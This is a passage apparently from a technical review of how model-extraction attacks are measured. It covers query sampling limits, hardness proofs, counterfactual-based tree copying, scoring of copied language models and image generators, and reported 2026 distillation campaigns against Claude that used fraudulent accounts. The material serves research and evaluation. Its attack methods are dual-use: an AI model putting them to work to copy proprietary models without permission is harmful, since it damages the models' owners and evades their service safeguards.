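| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% |

A single disagreement in 10,000 draws, as with the best copy of the Adult network, raises the limit to about 0.047%.

Even a limit of 0.03% leaves room for a great many inputs. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, and 0.03% of them is more than $10^{1884}$. That 0.03% could include every handwritten digit that anyone will ever photograph.

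The missed inputs can also be ordinary. Dimming an ordinary picture slightly can produce an image with no pixel in the brightest 2% of the range. All images with this property make up only $0.98^{784}$ of the space, or about one part in eight million. If two models disagreed on every one of them, 10,000 random images would have only a 0.13% chance of revealing the disagreement.

### Networks that hide a difference

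Jagielski and colleagues turned this weakness of sampling into a proof that some networks are extremely hard to copy exactly. They constructed networks that output zero everywhere except in a small box. The building block combines three ReLU neurons:

$$T(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{a+b}{2}\right)$$

This function is zero up to $a$, rises to a peak halfway between $a$ and $b$, falls back to zero at $b$ and stays there. To restrict $k$ features at once, the network uses one such function per feature, scales each peak to a height of 1, adds the functions and subtracts $k - 1$. A final ReLU sets negative results to zero. The output can be positive only if all $k$ features are within their ranges.

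The published proof divides each block by $b - a$, so each block peaks at only ½. With two or more features, the sum then never exceeds $k - 1$, and the network outputs zero everywhere. Dividing by $(b - a)/2$ instead fixes the construction, and the theorem still holds.

If each feature can take $p$ values and the box restricts $k$ features, the box can be as small as $p^{-k}$ of the input space. For example, a box that restricts three pixels with 256 levels each can be as small as one part in 16.8 million. A sample of 10,000 random images would then have a 0.06% chance of including one in the box. For a 95% chance, a scorer would need about 50 million images.

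Smarter queries do not help in the worst case. There are $p^k$ possible boxes, and a query that returns zero eliminates at most one of them. The number of queries needed to guarantee an exact copy therefore grows in proportion to $p^k$.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a result that the number of samples needed to train a copy of a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth. The result applies to learning methods that use only noisy averages over the data, which include the usual ways of training neural networks. Networks trained for real tasks may be much easier to copy than random ones.

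### Having the weights does not settle the question

A researcher with both models' weights does not have to rely on sampling. But Jagielski and colleagues proved that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, as is finding the largest difference between their outputs.

The proof uses another NP-hard problem, subset sum, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. For example, the list could be 3, 5, 8 and the total 11. The network has one input per number, which is 1 to include the number and 0 to leave it out. It adds up the included numbers and passes the sum to a three-neuron block with its peak at 11. The output is non-zero only for the input (1, 0, 1), because 3 + 8 = 11.

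This network differs from one that always outputs zero because some selection adds up to 11. If the required total were 12, no selection would reach it, and the two networks would be equivalent. Deciding whether they are equivalent is therefore as hard as solving the subset sum problem. Three numbers give only eight selections to check, but 100 numbers give about $10^{30}$.

The result concerns the hardest cases, so some claims of exact copying can still be true. However, an efficient attack needs some assumption that excludes those cases. A paper that claims an exact copy should state this assumption, even if the copy agreed with the original on every sampled input.

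If the target is a two-class logistic regression with $d$ features and returns exact probabilities, $d + 1$ suitable queries determine all its parameters, which proves that the copy agrees with it on every other input. The tree attack of Tramèr and colleagues also comes with a proof, but it assumes that every leaf gives a distinct reply and that no split creates an interval too narrow for the search to detect. The spam and steak trees violated the first assumption, and their copies were imperfect.

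*From Counterfactuals to Trees* obtains a guarantee from a service that explains its answers with counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a nearby input that receives a different label, such as the smallest increase in income that would turn a refused loan into an approved one. The attack works through the input space region by region:

1. It queries the centre of a region and asks for the closest input in that region with a different label.
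2. If there is one, the attack splits the region at the feature values that changed and examines each part in turn.
3. If there is none, the whole region must have the same label, and the attack records it.

When no regions are left, the copy is correct on every input. A single reply in the third step establishes the label of every input in a region, which random draws cannot do, however many are made. For COMPAS forests of 100 trees, the attack needed about 130 queries on average.

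The worst case takes many more queries. If a tree divides the space into a grid, with ten splits on each of five features, it has 161,051 regions, and the attack may need 322,101 queries. The guarantee also holds only if the service finds the closest counterfactual whenever one exists. Some services may use a quicker search that can miss it, and the attack would then give a whole region one label even though the target does not.

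## How is a copied language model or image generator scored?

A classifier picks one of a fixed set of labels, so it is easy to check whether two classifiers agree. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and many different answers can be equally good. Most services also choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Even an exact copy would therefore almost never match its target word for word. If the two have a 90% chance of choosing the same next token for as long as their texts are identical, they will write the same 100 tokens only about three times in 100,000.

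### The target's agreement with itself

Before judging a copy, a scorer therefore needs to know how often two runs of the target on the same input give the same answer. If a target answers "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, two runs match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, and an exact copy matches the target equally often.

Self-agreement is a reference point but not a ceiling, because a copy that always answers "cat" scores 70%. To catch such a copy, the scorer can also measure how often the copy agrees with itself. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that the target and the copy give answer $k$, then

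$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 = \sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2 - 2\sum_k p_k q_k$$

The sums on the right measure how often the target agrees with itself, how often the copy agrees with itself, and how often the two agree with each other. The result is 0 for an exact copy and $0.58 + 1 - 2 \times 0.70 = 0.18$ for the copy that always answers "cat". The calculation needs several sampled answers from each model, but not their probabilities.

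Some services let customers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token every time. This removes most of the randomness, but it hides any differences between the copy and the original in the less likely answers that ordinary users would sometimes see.

### Comparing the words

One option is to score the copy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, instead of comparing the two models' texts. This score is the equivalent of test accuracy and has the same weakness as evidence of copying.

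Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, which can be the true answer or the target's. It works for names and numbers but is too strict for longer answers. Word overlap gives partial credit by calculating the F-score, usually written F1, from the words the two answers share. If the target's answer is "in March 1988" and the copy's is "1988", precision is 1, recall is ⅓ and F1 is 0.5.

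Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) used both measures in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, an early study of copying language models. Their targets were versions of BERT, a Google network that analyses text but does not write it, so label agreement still worked for most tasks. One target classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.1% accuracy. Its copy, trained on the target's answers to sentences from Wikipedia, was 91.4% accurate and agreed with the target on 94.9% of reviews. For a target that answered yes-or-no questions, increasing the queries from 9,427 to 471,350 raised the copy's accuracy from 66.8% to 72.7% and its agreement from 72.5% to 84.7%.

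Another target answered questions from a collection called SQuAD by selecting words from a passage. The copier sent it nonsense questions made of words drawn at random from a passage, which was either a real Wikipedia paragraph or a string of random words. The researchers also trained five versions of the target that differed only in their random seeds. The agreement among these versions shows how much to expect without copying.

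| Evaluation questions | F1 between two versions of the target | F1 between a copy and its target |
|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| Nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Nonsense questions about random words | 41.2 | 50.5 |

The copy in the first two rows learned from Wikipedia passages, and the one in the last row from random words. Krishna and colleagues correctly interpret the low scores on nonsense as evidence of poor functional equivalence, but the copies still agreed with their target on nonsense more than another version of the target did. They had apparently learned some of the target's arbitrary answers to questions that have no sensible answer. On real questions, another version of the target agreed with the target more than the copy did.

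Word overlap becomes less reliable for longer answers. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" have an F1 of 0.92, while two good paraphrases may share few words. Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The scorer compares the two lists, usually with the cosine of the angle between them.

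A cosine of 0.85 means little by itself. Two answers to the same question often have similar embeddings just because they share a subject, and another embedding model might give 0.6 for the same pair. For comparison, the scorer should report the same measure for two answers from the target, and for the target and a model that did not learn from it. The formula for self-agreement also works with cosines, but it then measures the squared distance between the models' average embeddings, so it can miss differences in how much their answers vary.

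### Preference scores and the prompts behind them

Human raters can also compare an answer from the target with one from the copy, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. This measures quality rather than similarity, since a copy can win with an answer that the target would never give.

Papers often report how often raters found the copy "equal or better", which adds ties to wins. If an exact copy ties with its target in a share $t$ of comparisons, it should win half of the rest, so its score is

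$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

An exact copy therefore scores 50% if there are no ties and 70% if 40% of comparisons are ties.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that such scores can be misleading. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. With 255 prompts, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

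The copies were much worse at Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that people typed into Google. Before imitation training, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% correctly. Training on general ChatGPT conversations lowered its score to 15%. Training instead on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the benchmark raised the score to 27%, closing 7 of the 11 points between the original model and ChatGPT, which scored 31%.

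The copies' apparent success depended on which prompts the researchers scored. The copies learned to respond like an assistant from general conversations, which helped on the prompts that the raters saw, but those conversations contained little that helped with factual questions. The researchers had also removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. That was reasonable, but it excluded a skill on which the copies did not improve.

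The two tests also used different scoring methods. Gudibande and colleagues argue that the copies' confident, well-organised style hid factual errors from the raters. Exact-match scoring may have biased the benchmark against the copies, because a copy that learned to reply in full sentences can lose credit for a correct answer. The 6,000 special examples had answers of only a few words, so part of the gain from 20% to 27% may come from learning the right format. Scoring the same answers both ways, with raters who had time to check the facts, would separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scoring method.

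The study also compared style, and its reference point was a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt.

| Compared with one ChatGPT answer | Model before imitation | Copy trained on 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

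The copy's word overlap with ChatGPT was 42.5, and ChatGPT's overlap with itself was only 49.2. The copy had closed 77% of the gap between the original model's score and ChatGPT's. It was therefore close to ChatGPT in style, though it remained far behind in factual knowledge.

Many researchers now use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. In this study, GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested several judges, one of which scored about 8,700 answers from each of more than 30 models, and found that judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. A copier who uses the target as the judge may therefore get an inflated score, because imitation makes the copy more similar to the judge.

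### Comparing the probabilities of the next token

A scorer with enough access can avoid comparing sampled answers. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The scorer takes a text, shows both models the same beginning (the prefix), and calculates the KL divergence between their probabilities for the next token. The scorer then adds one more token of the text to the prefix and repeats the calculation. For a prompt $x$ and a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the per-token KL is

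$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, g(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the text before token $t$. An exact copy scores 0, however random its answers are.

The calculation requires the target's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, which commercial services seldom return. Two approximations require less:

- If the service returns the probability of each token it chose, the scorer can average $\log f(y_t) - \log g(y_t)$ over many sampled answers. Single terms can be negative, but the average approaches the KL divergence, provided that the reported probabilities are the ones used for sampling.
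- If the service returns only text, the scorer can average $-\log g(y_t)$, the copy's cross-entropy on the target's answers. This is the KL divergence plus the target's unknown entropy. If one copy scores 1.2 nats per token and another 1.0, the second has a KL that is 0.2 lower, but the scorer cannot tell how close either copy is to the target.

All these versions require the two models to divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "unhappy" as one token and the other as two, the scorer cannot directly compare their next-token probabilities, but can still compare the probabilities they give to complete answers.

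The choice of prefixes can change the result as much as the choice of inputs changes a classifier's score. Suppose the target begins 99% of its answers with "Yes" and 1% with "No". The copy does the same, and its KL for the next token is 0.01 nats after "Yes" but 2 nats after "No". Averaged over the target's own answers, that KL is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 2 \approx 0.03$$

On a set of human answers that are half "Yes" and half "No", it is about 1.0, more than 30 times as high, even though neither model has changed.

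Prefixes from the target's own answers have a special role. Let $F$ and $G$ be the two models' probabilities for complete answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(F \Vert G) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim F}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, g(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

so adding up the per-token values gives the divergence between complete answers only if the target wrote the prefixes. The sum also shows how small differences build up. A KL of 0.01 nats per token looks tiny, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 5 nats. The copy then typically gives the target's answers about 1/150 of the probability that the target gives them.

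However, prefixes written by the target don't show what happens after the copy makes its own mistake. For example, a copy might sometimes start repeating a sentence and never stop. If the target never repeats itself, none of the prefixes from its answers would reveal this problem. Also scoring the copy on prefixes from its own answers would reveal it.

### Similarity beyond shared ability

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problems with free text, but agreement on them needs a correction for chance, as it does for classifiers. *Great Models Think Alike* makes this correction with a measure called CAPA, which uses the models' probabilities instead of their chosen answers. If the two models give option $k$ probabilities $f_k$ and $g_k$, their observed agreement on a question is $\sum_k f_k g_k$, the probability that they would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its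 own probabilities. CAPA averages this over all questions to get $A$ and applies the correction $(A - e)/(1 - e)$. The chance agreement $e$ comes from the formula for independent errors, with each model's average probability for the right option in place of its accuracy.

An exact copy can score below 1 on CAPA. Suppose that on every four-option question the target assigns probability 0.7 to the right option and 0.3 to one wrong option. The observed agreement between the target and an exact copy is 0.58, and chance agreement is $0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52$, so CAPA is $0.06/0.48 = 0.125$. A copy that puts the 0.3 on a different wrong option scores about −0.06. The two copies get different scores, but a reader who does not know the target's score with itself might dismiss the exact copy as barely similar.

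The paper also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A copy of a leading model should therefore be compared with independent models of about the same ability. Weaker models would make the copy's similarity to its target look more unusual than it is.

### What counts of queries can and cannot show

In 2026, AI companies accused competitors of copying their models on a large scale. The public evidence mostly concerns how much data the competitors collected. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports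 that Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba.

These counts are evidence of large-scale querying, but they do not measure the resulting models. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it did not compare a model trained with Claude's answers to one trained without them. The counts also do not show which company's models gained the most. Alibaba's total is about 1,000 times DeepSeek's, but its models may not have gained 1,000 times as much. In the ChatGPT study, 6,000 well-chosen examples improved factual accuracy, while tens of thousands of general conversations reduced it.

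Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences reduce the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same range in another form, with distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Neither figure measures how much worse the distillers' next models will be.

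US officials and outside experts have drawn different conclusions about distillation's effect. A joint advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. It bases this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show effort rather than results. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 first came out in early 2025, months before either of those models, so their answers could have contributed only to later versions.

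Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had taken a more cautious view in April in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She told senators that public information did not make clear how much distillation was helping Chinese developers. She considered it unlikely to be the main factor, and noted that distillation supports part of a training process but cannot copy a whole model. The published evidence better supports the cautious view, though the companies and agencies may have evidence they have not released.

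Matching a model's performance is also not in itself evidence of extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research that replicated "GPT-3.5-like performance" with minimal resources, but a developer can also reach that level through better pretraining.

The clearest way to isolate the gain from distillation is to train the same base model twice, using the same prompts and the same amount of computation. One version learns from the target's answers, and the other from those of another source, such as people or the developer's own models. The difference in their scores is the contribution of the target's answers.

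Krishna and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They took a network with no language pretraining and trained it on real SQuAD questions. It reached an F1 of 79.6 with human answers and 79.5 with the target's, so using the target's answers would have saved a copier the cost of labelling without improving accuracy.

Their other results show how much a copy's score depends on the copier's starting point. When the queries were nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, that network scored only 58.9. A copy of the same target that started from BERT scored 86.1, and one that started from XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, scored 89.2, even though the target was a BERT model.

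Outsiders usually cannot run this test on a commercial model, because they lack its base model and training data. They can check whether the model's answers are closer to the target's than comparable models' answers are, but neither result is conclusive. Gudibande and colleagues collected their general ChatGPT data from public sources without using OpenAI's service, so a model can resemble ChatGPT because it was trained on text freely available online. A model can also benefit from the target without sounding like it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and such grades can guide training without supplying text to imitate.

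### Image generators

An image generator has no correct output for each input, so scorers usually compare large collections of images. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained image classifier called Inception turns every image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its content. The scorer calculates the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these numbers for each collection. The covariance matrix records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For collections 1 and 2,

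$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single number per image, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 0 and 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the FID is 2. Lower scores are better.

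*Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2021) uses FID to score copies of generators that turn random numbers into pictures. Its "accuracy" is the FID between the copy's images and the target's, so it measures agreement with the target. Its "fidelity" is the FID between the copy's images and the target's *training data*, which makes it more like test accuracy. Both are distances, so lower is better. The paper's printed FID formula omits the square on the first term.

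The table shows results for generators of church photographs, each copied with 50,000 generated images. PGGAN and SNGAN are two generator designs, and PGGAN is the stronger one.

| Target | Copy | From target to training data | From copy to target ("accuracy") | From copy to training data ("fidelity") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | 5.88 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | 5.88 | 6.11 | 14.05 |
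| SNGAN | PGGAN | 12.72 | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 12.72 | 8.76 | 30.04 |

The second and third rows show why the two distances need separate names. The copy in the third row is much closer to its target than the copy in the second row is to its own, but it is slightly farther from the real photographs because its target was a worse generator.

A copy can also improve its "fidelity" without imitating the target better. When Hu and Pang copied an SNGAN that generated faces, the copy's distance from the training data was 17.32. Adding 10% of the real training photographs to the copy's training reduced the distance to 11.04, and 30% reduced it to 7.89, close to the target's 7.60. With enough real photographs, a copy could score better than the target, which would be impossible if "fidelity" meant agreement with the target.

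Hu and Pang call one of their extractions "perfect" because the copied face generator's images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 1.02 from the target's. Two finite batches of images from the same generator also have an FID above zero, so the FID between two batches of the target's own images would be a baseline for judging the 1.02. Even an FID of zero would not prove that the generators are the same, because FID compares only the averages and covariances of image features.

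FID also doesn't depend on which input produced which image. If a copied text-to-image model drew cats when asked for dogs and dogs when asked for cats, its images could have the same distribution as the target's, as long as users requested both equally often. To detect the swap, a scorer has to compare several images from each model for the same prompt and check whether the copy's images differ from the target's more than the target's differ from each other.

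## Why are published scores rarely comparable, and what would make them so?

Two scores are comparable only if the researchers copied similar targets, gave the copier similar help and scored the copies in the same way. In a 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues examined how often studies meet these conditions. They gathered 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and studied the largest group, 47 papers on training copies of image classifiers.

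### What 47 papers had in common

The reviewers sorted the papers by what the copier has to work with:

- The copier's images may come from the same source as the target's training data, from another source on the same subject, or from an unrelated source. Some copiers use no real images at all.
- The target may return labels, probabilities, or explanations of its answers.
- The copier may use the target's architecture or a different one.

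This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Few papers stated their assumptions, and some did not follow the ones they stated, so the reviewers inferred most of the assumptions from the experiments. They listed each paper under every combination it tested or, if it left out a detail, under every combination that might apply.

The most common combination, in which the copier used unrelated images, received only labels and had a different architecture, appeared in at most 11 papers. A quarter of the combinations had no papers, and more than half had three or fewer.

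Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must stay within one combination. That rule excludes some useful comparisons, such as running the same attack with and without probabilities to learn what they add. It is also insufficient, because two papers with the same combination can still use different targets and test sets.

The 24 combinations also leave out pretraining because so few papers mention it. Only 7 of the 47 papers reported whether the target started from pretrained weights, and 18 reported this for the substitute. The omission matters because the choice of pretrained backbone made a large difference in the bird experiment by Wang and colleagues.

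The papers used more than 20 datasets for their targets. CIFAR-10 appeared in 38 papers, MNIST in 21, Fashion-MNIST in 18, SVHN in 15, a collection of German traffic signs in 13 and CIFAR-100 in 8. Papers that share a dataset may still have different targets. The most common target architecture, ResNet-34, appeared in 20 papers, while 13 papers used custom networks and 6 did not fully describe the target.

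Query budgets varied even more. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, but attacks without real images often used millions. The attacks with real images mostly sent between 0.01 and 1 query per image in the target's training set, while the attacks with millions of queries sent at least 100 per image.

No measure appeared in all 47 papers. Test accuracy was the most common, and label agreement was often missing. Even the papers that reported transfer rates used very different limits on how much an input could be altered.

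### One word, several measures

Papers that seem to report the same measure may not do so, because the field has no settled vocabulary.

| Term | Who uses it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction accuracy | Tramèr and colleagues | Label agreement, on test data or uniform inputs |
| Fidelity | Jagielski and colleagues | Label agreement on a chosen distribution, or in one experiment a looser match based on the five likeliest classes |
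| Fidelity | *Faithful to What?* | $R^2$ between a network's numerical outputs and those of a simpler imitation |
| Transferability | Oliynyk and colleagues | Share of adversarial examples that also fool the target |
| Transferability | Zhao and colleagues | How well the copy works on other tasks or datasets |

The 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues lists "extraction accuracy" and "fidelity" as separate measures. It defines extraction accuracy as the copy's ability to mimic the target's predictions on a test dataset, and fidelity as the consistency of the two models' predictions on the same test samples. For a classifier, both definitions describe label agreement. The survey adds that fidelity captures how precisely the copy reproduces the target's decision boundaries, but agreement on test samples cannot show this, because most test images lie far from any boundary.

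The same survey defines "extraction efficiency" as the relationship between extraction accuracy and the number of queries. That could mean a ratio, a slope or a whole curve, and these measures could rank the same two attacks differently.

Even a single paper can use "fidelity" in two senses. Jagielski and colleagues describe it in their summary as matching the target "on any input", but their formal definition requires agreement only on a distribution that the copier chooses.

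The difference between label agreement and $R^2$ can be very large. Suppose a two-class target gives four inputs probabilities of 0.90, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.10 for the positive class. Here are two possible copies:

| Copy's probabilities | Label agreement | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.48, 0.52, 0.10 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 0.60, 0.51, 0.49, 0.40 | 100% | 0.44 |

Each copy has almost perfect "fidelity" in one sense and poor fidelity in the other, and neither sense measures whether its answers are correct. *Faithful to What?* found imitations of neural networks that matched the networks' outputs with a high $R^2$ but predicted the real data worse than a simple linear model trained directly on that data.

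Descriptions of the attack are ambiguous too. Some researchers call an attack "data-free" only if it uses no real data at any stage. Others use the term when the substitute learns only from artificial images, even if a generator trained on real photographs produced them. "Original data" can also mean either the exact images that the target learned from or new images from the same source. A target often labels its own training images almost perfectly, so its answers on them reveal little about its mistakes compared with its answers on new images.

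Oliynyk and colleagues also distinguish the query budget, which is the limit set on an attack's queries, from the number of queries the attack needs. If a researcher allows 50,000 queries but the copy stops improving after 8,000, a reader who sees only the budget will think the attack needs about six times as many queries as it does.

### Three papers that each report 95%

Suppose three papers each report a score of 95% for their copy. Paper A reports the copy's test accuracy and gives the target's accuracy as 99%. Paper B reports how often the copy's labels match the target's on test data. Paper C reports the copy's accuracy divided by the target's. Papers B and C do not give the target's accuracy.

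The accuracies of the target and the extracted model limit how often the two can agree, and each paper leaves open where agreement falls within those limits. Because the target accuracy is missing, the table uses two possible values for it.

| Paper | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99%, as reported | 95% | 94% to 96% |
| B | If 99% | 94% to 96% | 95% |
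| B | If 80% | 75% to 85% | 95% |
| C | If 99% | 94% | 93% to 95% |
| C | If 80% | 76% | 56% to 96% |

Paper A is the most informative, because the two measures can differ only slightly when the target is almost always right. Paper B shows that the copy closely matches the target on test data, but not whether either model performs the task well. Paper C is the least informative, because if its target is right 80% of the time, the two models might disagree on almost half of the test set.

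Accuracy relative to the target's is also a flawed measure. It can exceed 100%, because a copy can be more accurate than its target, and it can give a useless model a high score. On the credit records described earlier, a program that calls every applicant "good" is right 93.3% of the time, so it would score 95% relative to a target that is right 98% of the time.

If all three targets are right 99% of the time, the ranges for both measures overlap, so the copies could rank in almost any order. Even with the missing figures filled in, the scores would not be comparable if the papers used different tasks. An accuracy of 95% would be unremarkable for handwritten digits, but the CIFAR-100 target that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues attacked was right on only 76.38% of test images.

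### Choices that can move a score

Two papers can define a measure identically, use the same dataset and still differ in ways that a reader cannot see.

One such choice is to alter the test set. A researcher who needs realistic queries may use half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the attack and score the copy on the other half. For an agreement of 94%, this raises the standard error from 0.24 to 0.34 percentage points. The score also covers different images from those in earlier papers, so nobody can compare the copies image by image.

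Another is to choose when to stop training. Researchers usually save several versions of a network during training, and some report the one with the best test score. Suppose 20 saved versions all have a true agreement of 90%. On 10,000 test images, the standard error of each score is 0.3 points. If the sampling errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 0.6 points too high on average. With 126 test records, as in the Boston housing data, it would be about 5 points too high. In practice the effect is smaller because the versions give mostly the same labels.

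Choosing the version on a separate validation set avoids this bias, but a copier has to pay for the target to label that set. If one paper trains on 1,000 queries and picks the best version using another 5,000, its attack uses as many queries as one that trains on 6,000, but appears to use only a sixth as many if the paper counts only the training queries. Trial runs can also go uncounted. A researcher who tries five ways of choosing queries and publishes only the best may have sent five times as many queries as the paper mentions.

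The number of runs can matter more than any of these choices. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 attacks on graph neural networks, which make predictions about items linked in a network, such as products that people buy together. It ran each attack three times. On a graph of computer products, one attack's agreement averaged 67.9% at the second-smallest query budget, with a standard deviation of 45.4 points.

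Because agreement cannot exceed 100%, those two numbers mean that one run must have scored about 16% or less and the other two at least about 88%. No run was near the average, so a researcher who ran the attack once would have published either a very high score or a very low one. With so few runs, listing every score is more informative than giving an average and a standard deviation.

### What would make scores comparable

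Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers state the whole threat model before they start: the copier's data, the target's replies, both architectures, any pretraining and the query budget. They also recommend copying the same target as earlier papers, or training a new one to about the same accuracy. Reusing the same weights is much safer. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy is a poor guide to which of two similar models is easier to copy.

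The reviewers recommend scoring on an unmodified test set and reporting both test accuracy and label agreement, since neither measure can replace the other. With these two measures and the target's accuracy, a reader can also calculate a chance-corrected score. The recommendations don't cover repeated runs or which saved version of the model to score. Good practice would be to fix the stopping rule in advance and repeat the whole attack, including the choice of queries, with new random seeds.

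Comparisons also need a matched baseline. If a new attack also uses a better training method and a larger substitute model, a higher score does not show which change helped. *SoK* therefore recommends changing one thing at a time. One study it reviews trained copies of image classifiers with and without explanations of the target's answers, otherwise using the same design. The explanations added 1.25 points of accuracy on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. Testing only on MNIST would have suggested that explanations make little difference.

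Taking a baseline's score from an earlier paper is risky. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* reports that DFME, an attack that uses no real images, reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries. When the developers of MEGEX, a newer attack, reran DFME with the same number of queries, it reached 81.13%, according to *SoK*. MEGEX reached 91.61%, so its advantage is 10.5 percentage points over the rerun but only 3.5 over the earlier figure.

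Rerunning an earlier attack is in principle fairer than quoting its published score, because both attacks then face the same conditions. But researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival method than their own. Reporting both the rerun score and the published one, and explaining the difference, would help readers judge the comparison.

The MEGEX result also shows why *SoK* recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries instead of reporting one final score. MEGEX matched the rerun's 81.13% after 2.5 million queries, one-eighth as many as the rerun used, and a comparison only at 20 million would have missed this. A curve also shows when the ranking of attacks depends on the number of queries. For example, one attack may lead another by 70% to 60% at 1,000 queries but trail it by 85% to 92% at 10,000. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* plots such curves for its attacks on decision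 trees and random forests.

A curve lets readers compare attacks by the agreement they reach with the same number of queries, or by the number of queries they need to reach the same agreement. The second comparison is less reliable where the curve is nearly flat. For the MixMatch copies by Jagielski and colleagues, each doubling of the queries added about 1.3 points of agreement, so an error of half a point in the measured agreement changes the estimated number of queries by about 30%.

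Attacks must also be compared at the same level of agreement. In their graph benchmark, Zhao and colleagues instead report the budget at which each attack reaches 90% of its own best agreement. Suppose one attack peaks at 50% agreement and reaches 45% with 100 queries, while another peaks at 95% and reaches 85.5% with 1,000 queries. The weaker attack looks ten times as efficient, even if the stronger one passed 45% after 50 queries.

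### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark can enforce many of these rules, because everyone uses the same targets, data and code. Two such benchmarks appeared in 2026, for kinds of model that the review of image classifiers did not cover.

*GraphIP-Bench* covers ten graphs, three architectures and five query budgets. It divides the data for its main task into four separate sets, for training the target, validation, queries and testing, so a copier's queries can't overlap with the test data. It also tests each attack with different information available, such as the items' features without the links between them, and reports accuracy and agreement for every setting.

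For language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* introduces MEA-Bench, which compares six attacks and ten defences. In the attack experiments, a copier normally sends 1,000 queries to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trains the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the text answers. The questions come from 12 public collections and are separate from the test questions. The benchmark scores the copy's ability and its similarity to the target separately.

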